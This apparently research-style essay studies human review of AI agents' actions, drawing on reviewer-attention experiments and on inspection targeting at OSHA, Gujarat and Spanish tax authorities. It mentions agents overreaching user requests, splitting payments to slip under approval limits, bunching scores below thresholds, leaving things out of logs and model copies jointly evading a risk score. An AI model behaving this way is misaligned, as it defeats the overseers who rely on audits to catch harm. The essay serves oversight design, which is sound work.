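People often overlook things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find targets in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One explanation for this *low-prevalence effect* is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute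 it mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Experts also miss more when the cases are mixed into routine work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (WBUR, a Boston radio station, 2011) describes a study in which researchers inserted 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same 100 scans in one sitting.

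How often people catch a target also depends on how rare that kind of target is. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In the hypothetical audit queue, only one flag in 480 (about 0.2%) is real, and any particular kind of attack is even rarer. Reading a command is different from searching an image, so the miss rates from these experiments may not apply. But reviewers of agents' actions probably also miss more when real cases are rare.

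The monitor's opinion can also influence the reviewer. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of how people review code with AI, cites evidence that people respond less to alarms after repeated false alarms, and that long use of an opinionated language model shifts their judgement. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that explanations can make people rely too heavily on automated advice unless the explanations make the advice easier to check.

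Deference to the monitor's score would do the most damage in random audits of low-scoring actions, because those audits are meant to find the monitor's mistakes. A reviewer who knows that an action scored low may clear it without looking closely. To reduce this risk, the organisation can mix these audits with the flagged actions and hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

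### Studies of people supervising agents

Recent experiments with AI agents have found higher catch rates than Anthropic did, but in tests where bad actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that overreached. Their approval rate depended heavily on the action: 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, 35% let the assistant read private messages, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

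Another group first wrote rules for four types of action, choosing whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first, or could never act. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Yet these participants approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. They had chosen "ask first" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later. Yan assigned later participants only to this group, so recruitment was not fully random. Still, the result suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful.

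Better information can help reviewers catch unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. Many requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps. For example, an agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file that it had built from forbidden data. Each participant used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
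|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from summarising the consequence could be due to chance, and the analysis was exploratory.

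The better prompt, which included a consequence summary, also took reviewers twice as long to answer as the short description. In an hour, a reviewer could answer about 220 short prompts or 108 with a summary. If every action were equally likely to be harmful, reviewers would catch about 20% more harmful actions with the short prompts because they would see more actions. But a ranked queue puts the most suspicious actions first. Reviewers catch more with summaries if the extra actions they could have seen with short prompts contain fewer than about two thirds as many harmful ones as the first 108. A detailed prompt therefore suits a queue with most of the harmful actions near the top.

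Evidence of declining attention also comes from real work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

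Better code from the agents could also explain more approvals and fewer comments, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which approved changes later proved faulty.

### When more flags mean fewer catches

If reviewers pay less attention as they review more actions, flagging more actions can lead them to catch fewer harmful ones. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions, 83 of which were unsafe to run without approval. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the unsafe ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the unsafe ones through.

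Turan acknowledges that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people. The result also depends on the order of the queue. An extra review can tire the reviewer only for later actions, so it does no harm if the most dangerous actions come first.

A hypothetical example shows how much the order of audits matters. One harmful action occurs each day. With a high threshold, the monitor flags 50 actions a day, including the harmful one on 60% of days. With a lower threshold, it flags 100, including the harmful one on 70% of days. A reviewer recognises a harmful action 80% of the time in the first 50 audits of the day and 24% of the time after that, roughly the same proportional drop as in Anthropic's experiment.

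| Arrangement | Calculation | Days on which the harmful action is caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flags, one reviewer | 0.60 × 0.80 | 48% |
| 100 flags in random order, one reviewer | 0.70 × 0.52 | 36% |
| 100 flags, highest scores first, one reviewer | 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.24 | 50% |
| 100 flags, two reviewers with 50 each | 0.70 × 0.80 | 56% |

Lowering the threshold therefore makes the result worse if the flags arrive in random order, because half of the real cases now reach a tired reviewer. Sorting the flags by score turns the loss into a small gain. But if a longer queue makes the reviewer hurry from the start, a drop in recognition from 80% to 76% in the first 50 audits would be enough to erase that gain.

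An organisation can't sort actions this way while they are waiting for approval, so it should set a stricter limit on how many it holds and share them among reviewers so that nobody reviews many in a row. In the example, adding a second reviewer helps far more than giving the first reviewer another 50 flags.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can find out how attentive its reviewers are by planting harmful-looking actions in the queue and counting how many they recognise. Real attacks are too rare for this. If the organisation plants five cases among a reviewer's 100 daily audits, it will have 100 results after 20 working days. If the reviewer recognised 80 of them, the reviewer's true recognition rate for such cases is probably between 71% and 87%.

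Planted cases may also improve attention by making real ones seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among similar shapes, and a T was present in 10% of searches. The students found a larger share of the Ts in 250 ordinary searches when these were mixed with 50 test searches that each contained a T and gave immediate feedback. False alarms stayed rare.

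The benefit of test searches depended on how similar their targets were to the real ones. When people had to look for two different letters, their detection of each improved in proportion to how often it appeared in the test searches. Test searches helped even without feedback, but then only for the letter tested more often. An organisation that plants only obvious deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at finding deletions but little better at noticing a slow data leak.

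Airports use a similar method. Software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. According to research that Becker and colleagues cite, detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven possible remedies for missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. However, double screening takes twice as much reviewer time, so test cases could still be worth using even if they improved detection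 somewhat less.

Improving reviewers' attention may take more tests than measuring it. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one in six searches was a test. At that rate, tests would take up about 17 of a reviewer's 100 daily audits. Five tests a day might be enough to measure attention well without making harmful actions seem common enough to change how carefully reviewers look.

The test cases also have to resemble real actions closely, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests instead of dangerous actions. As in Anthropic's experiment, the organisation should change only what the reviewer sees, so that approving a planted command never runs it. It should reveal each test right after the decision, so that nobody investigates a false incident, and keep the planted records out of the benign data it uses to set thresholds.

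Spreading the cases across the working day would also let the organisation measure how quickly attention falls. With 50 results from each half of a shift, it could easily detect a drop from 80% to 24%, but probably not one from 80% to 70%. It could then base each reviewer's daily limit on measured performance instead of an assumed fatigue curve.

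## Risk-targeted inspection in other fields

Government inspectors, like the people who review AI agents, don't have time to check everything. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them. The firms it oversees can respond to inspection by becoming safer or by changing what they report.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

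From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose some of the workplaces it inspected by their rate of serious injuries two years earlier. Each year it put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Local offices that couldn't inspect a whole list entered the number they could, and software picked that many at random.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to measure the inspections' effect. Their sample contains 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010, of which the software selected 6,977 for inspection. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

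They then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by choosing the same number of workplaces differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post about the study, quotes the results:

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to OSHA's program |
|---|---|
| OSHA's lists and lottery | 1.0 |
| Highest injuries over several past years | 1.9 |
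| Highest injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

The simplest change, looking at four years of injuries instead of one, produced three quarters of the possible improvement. According to the blog post, a workplace's injury rate can jump in a single year because of one accident whose cause the firm quickly fixes. An organisation that scores its agents on past behaviour has the same reason to use several weeks of records.

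The last two rows compare ranking by predicted injuries with ranking by predicted benefit. The first resembles ranking by expected loss, and the second also accounts for how much of that loss an inspection can prevent. Accounting for this added little here, but it probably matters more for AI agents, because how much loss an audit prevents can depend on its timing.

These are estimates of what OSHA could have achieved, not results of actual inspections. Johnson and colleagues found similar benefits when they trained the models only on data that OSHA would have had at the time, so the estimates don't depend on hindsight. The benefit of a single inspection is less certain. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports the analysis the researchers specified in advance. In that analysis, selection by the lottery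 reduced serious injuries by 3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries. The published figure is higher partly because it covers another year and accounts for unselected workplaces that OSHA inspected later.

OSHA's score also relied on employers' own injury reports. According to The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), targeting by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that were fully compliant. It also missed firms whose low rates came from inaccurate reporting, and firms with dangerous conditions that had not yet hurt anyone. An agent with a clean record may likewise have been lucky or have left things out of its logs.

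OSHA partly addressed this by adding some workplaces to its inspection lists because they had reported very few injuries or had not answered the survey. It also compared a random sample of survey answers with the employers' own injury logs and imposed large fines for false answers. An organisation could similarly audit some agents whose logs are unusually clean or incomplete, and compare their logs with records the agents cannot edit.

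### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of more inspections with less targeting in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they divided 960 industrial plants into two equal groups and doubled the inspection rate in one. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. Officials who decided whether to act against a plant did not know which group it was in.

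The extra inspections did little to reduce pollution. Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that, among plants that had not received a separate reminder letter, 59.5% of the control group's pollution readings met the legal standard. Doubling the inspections raised this share by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* adds that the small drop in pollution came mainly from firms that would otherwise have been just above the limit.

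Duflo and colleagues compared random inspections of plants with inspections the regulator chose itself, and the random ones found fewer extreme violators. They fitted a model to the regulator's choices and found that these were heavily skewed toward the plants expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations with this model, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

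The threefold figure depends on the model, which assumes that the regulator chooses inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. The finding that random inspections caught fewer extreme violators comes directly from the experiment. This finding suggests letting experienced reviewers choose some of the audits. An organisation could test this by comparing how often the audits they choose reveal a problem with how often randomly selected audits do.

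A factor of three is small compared with the earlier hypothetical example, in which ranking AI agents' actions by suspicion was hundreds of times better than choosing at random. The difference is mainly due to the base rate. About 40% of readings in the Gujarat control group broke the standard, so even a perfect ranking could find only about 2.5 times as many violations as a random choice. Any further advantage has to come from finding the worst violations. A good score can improve on random choice far more when only one action in 100,000 is harmful.

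The regulator's response after an inspection was also weak. When a plant's last reading was more than five times the limit, officials took no action about 70% of the time. Four months after first inspecting one plant, they ordered it to close, and it installed new equipment 16 days later. Officials found the equipment inadequate, ordered another closure, and accepted the plant's changes nine months after the process began. An AI agent could take millions of actions in that time, so whoever audits it needs the authority to stop it immediately.

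### Spanish firms below a tax threshold

In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. These firms face more frequent audits and must provide more information. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that an unusually large number of firms report revenue just below the threshold, a pattern called *bunching*.

Bunching is measurable even though nobody observes what each firm would have reported without the threshold. The usual method has four steps:

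1. Group firms into narrow bins by reported revenue and count the firms in each.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many firms each omitted bin would contain if the threshold made no difference.
4. Add up the excess in the bins just below the threshold.

If $n_j$ is the actual number of firms in bin $j$ and $\hat n_j$ is the number the curve predicts, the excess is

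$$E=\sum_{j\ \text{just below}}(n_j-\hat n_j).$$

Suppose each bin is €100,000 wide and the curve predicts 100 firms per bin near €6 million. If the three bins just below the threshold contain 130, 160 and 210 firms, the excess is 200 firms. Those firms must have come from above the threshold, where 200 firms would normally fill two bins. The largest firm that moved would otherwise have reported about €6.2 million, so it cut its reported revenue by about 3%. If only half the firms above the threshold were able or willing to move, the 200 must have come from four bins, and the largest cut would be about 6%.

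In *Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies*, an earlier draft, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2013) used financial statements from almost all Spanish firms for 1999 to 2007. They calculated that the marginal firm reduced its reported revenue by up to 7.5%, reporting just below €6 million instead of about €6.5 million.

The response was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. The two economists conclude that closer monitoring is more effective when there are records to check. AI agents usually leave detailed logs, which should make audits more effective. But detailed logs also give an agent with something to hide more reason to avoid an audit.

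The theory of threshold avoidance predicts that organisations will try to stay under a fixed threshold, and the Spanish data confirm that real firms do this, even when that means changing their accounts. An agent that splits a payment to stay under an approval limit is doing much the same thing.

American workplaces did not respond in the same way. A workplace just above the cutoff for OSHA's primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than one just below it. Yet Johnson and colleagues found no bunching below the cutoffs. They point out that the cutoffs were hard to predict because they depended on injuries from two years earlier and usually changed every year. Misreporting was also risky because OSHA checked the reports.

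The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a moving threshold, but together they suggest avoiding a threshold that is fixed, well known and based on unchecked reports. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so some may never have considered the cutoff. An organisation can't assume that its AI agents are equally unaware of its threshold.

The same data include workplaces that faced a higher risk of inspection because they were just above a cutoff, but that OSHA did not select. They had about as many injuries the following year as unselected workplaces just below the cutoff. The most precise comparison makes a reduction of more than about 5% unlikely. The measured benefits therefore came from the inspections themselves rather than from the threat of them. This is only weak evidence about the effect of announced audit rates, because these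 workplaces may not have known that their risk of inspection had risen.

### Looking for bunching in risk scores

An organisation can easily apply the bunching method to its own risk scores. The main complication is that language models tend to give round numbers, so a cluster of scores at 50 may be unrelated to a threshold at 51. Moving the threshold helps to separate the two explanations. If the cluster moves with it, agents are probably responding to the threshold, but if the cluster stays at 50, the cause is probably the monitor's tendency to give round numbers.

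The method can detect widespread avoidance but not a rare attacker. In the earlier example with a threshold of 60, agents took 1,600 harmless actions a day that scored between 40 and 60. If these are evenly spread, about 2,400 fall at each point on the scale over 30 days, plus or minus about 49 from random variation. Thirty harmful actions all shifted to a score of 59 would not be noticeable. If agents had learned to phrase 20 ordinary requests a day so that they scored 59, the extra 600 would be obvious.

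Thresholds based on size can also draw attention away from small cases that add up to a large loss. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) note that tax authorities tend to concentrate their audits on large firms, although small firms account for 43% of the UK's unpaid tax. The way an organisation judges its auditors can instead push them towards small cases. According to Conversable Economist, the US tax agency often audits people on low incomes because computer records make their mistakes easy to prove. Ten audits of very rich people might find only one error, but that error could be worth \$500,000. Judging reviewers by the share of their audits that find a problem would similarly encourage them to choose minor, obvious cases.

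### When inspections supply the training data

Customs officers also choose what to inspect by considering both the likelihood of fraud and the money at stake. *GraphFC* (2023), a system for detecting customs fraud, ranks shipments by two predictions: the chance that the importer has understated the shipment's value and the revenue an inspection would recover. Customs services inspect few shipments, so the system has to learn from few confirmed results.

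Those results are not a random sample, which creates the *selective-label problem*. A model trained on past inspections ranks new shipments, and officers inspect only the highest-ranked ones and label them fraudulent or honest. The model then trains on these new labels, which contain nothing about the kinds of shipment it ranked low, so if fraud moves to one of those kinds, the labels won't show it.

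Suppose officers have inspected thousands of shipments on one route and know that 5% are fraudulent. On a newer route the true rate is 10%, but the first 20 inspections find nothing, which has a 12% chance of happening. A common correction for small samples adds one fraudulent and one honest shipment to the count, which gives an estimate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Officers who always choose the route with the higher estimate will never inspect the newer route again, so its estimate will stay at 4.5%.

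An estimate that is too high gets corrected because officers keep inspecting the route. If the first 20 inspections had found four frauds, the estimate would be 23%, and further inspections would bring it down towards 10%. Ranking by predicted fraud therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. Testing the model on inspected shipments wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test would also leave out the neglected route.

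*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) analyses how insurers should choose which claims to investigate. It proves that a company that always investigates the claims most likely to be fraudulent may never learn the true pattern of fraud. Choosing claims at random with equal probability avoids this but finds little fraud when fraud is rare. As a compromise, the paper proposes making each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud.

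Another solution is to reserve a fixed share of inspections for exploration. If officers with 100 inspections a day spent five of them on the neglected route, they would expect to find about ten frauds in 20 days. The route's estimated fraud rate would rise to about 9%, moving it to the top of the ranking. If its true fraud rate were only 1%, the five inspections would reduce the expected number of frauds found each day only slightly, from 5 to 4.8.

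Exploration doesn't always help. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a credit-card experiment in which the model learned the most from checking only the transactions most likely to be fraudulent. When fraud is rare, a random check nearly always finds an honest transaction, which the model could have predicted. Each confirmed fraud is more informative, and investigators find most of them at the top of the ranking. The two results are compatible because a model trained this way can learn quickly about familiar fraud and still never discover an unfamiliar kind. The best share of checks to use for exploration therefore depends on how common fraud is and how quickly it changes.

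### Exploratory audits of AI agents

Harmful actions by AI agents may be much rarer than customs fraud. In the running example, if reviewers divided 100 audits between flagged and unflagged actions in proportion to the harm expected in each group, 17 would go to unflagged actions. Their chance of auditing a flagged harmful action on a given day would fall from 21% to 17%, and the 17 exploratory audits would almost never find a harmful action.

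A monitor therefore can't learn about serious attacks from exploration, but exploration can reveal more common problems. If one unflagged action in 100 slightly exceeded what the user had authorised, 17 audits a day would find such an action about every six days.

Reviewers can search directly for rarer problems. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* describes "guided learning", in which investigators look for examples of fraud themselves instead of only labelling the cases a model selects. A reviewer of AI agents could, for example, search a month of logs for every transfer to a newly created account. Such a search covers far more actions than a random sample, but it finds only the kinds of harm someone thought to search for.

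Reviewers also have to decide what unit they are learning about. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that investigators check individual transactions to find stolen cards. One confirmed fraud is a reason to examine the card's other transactions. Similarly, when an agent takes a harmful action, reviewers should examine the rest of its session, and then other agents that had the same instructions or read the same documents.

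Random selection also helps evaluate the audit rule. Johnson and colleagues could compare four ways of targeting inspections only because OSHA had used a lottery among workplaces with similar records. If inspectors had worked down the list, nobody could have separated the effect of an inspection from the differences between workplaces. An organisation that chooses some audits at random and records each action's chance of selection can later estimate how a different rule would have performed.

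### Differences between firms and AI agents

An inspected firm may keep its improvements for years, partly because it could face penalties. OSHA usually fined workplaces where it found violations, and Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close. An audit of an AI agent has no such lasting effect unless the organisation changes the agent's instructions, permissions or underlying model. But a software change can reach every copy of an agent at once, while OSHA has to visit each workplace separately. A single audit could therefore do much more good than a single inspection if it leads to such a change.

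Firms also change slowly. Johnson and colleagues' model used records from previous years to predict injuries over the following five years, and it explained about 68% of the variation between workplaces that OSHA had not selected. An agent's past audits, however, may stop being a good guide as soon as its supplier updates the model. After an update, an organisation should rely less on the agent's record and temporarily audit more of its actions at random.

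Targeting worked in Gujarat because some plants were much dirtier than others. Copies of one AI model may all have the same tendencies, in which case those tendencies give no reason to audit one copy more than another. The copies differ more usefully in what they can access, what they have read and what their users have asked for. A contextual risk score measures these differences directly, so it may suit AI agents better than a score based mainly on each agent's history.

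The Spanish firms each decided separately whether to stay below the threshold, and some didn't respond to it. Copies of one model, however, could all find the same way around a score on the same day, and the catch rate would collapse instead of declining gradually. The organisation can reduce this risk by updating the model in a few agents first and comparing their scores and audit results with those of the rest.

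Identical behaviour also makes a fault easier to find. If one agent takes a harmful action once a day and reviewers audit 1% of such actions at random, they will need 100 days on average to find it. If 100 copies each take the same action once a day, the reviewers have a 63% chance of finding it on the first day. This advantage disappears if the shared fault appears only in rare circumstances, because reviewers may then see none of the harmful actions until many copies meet those circumstances at once.
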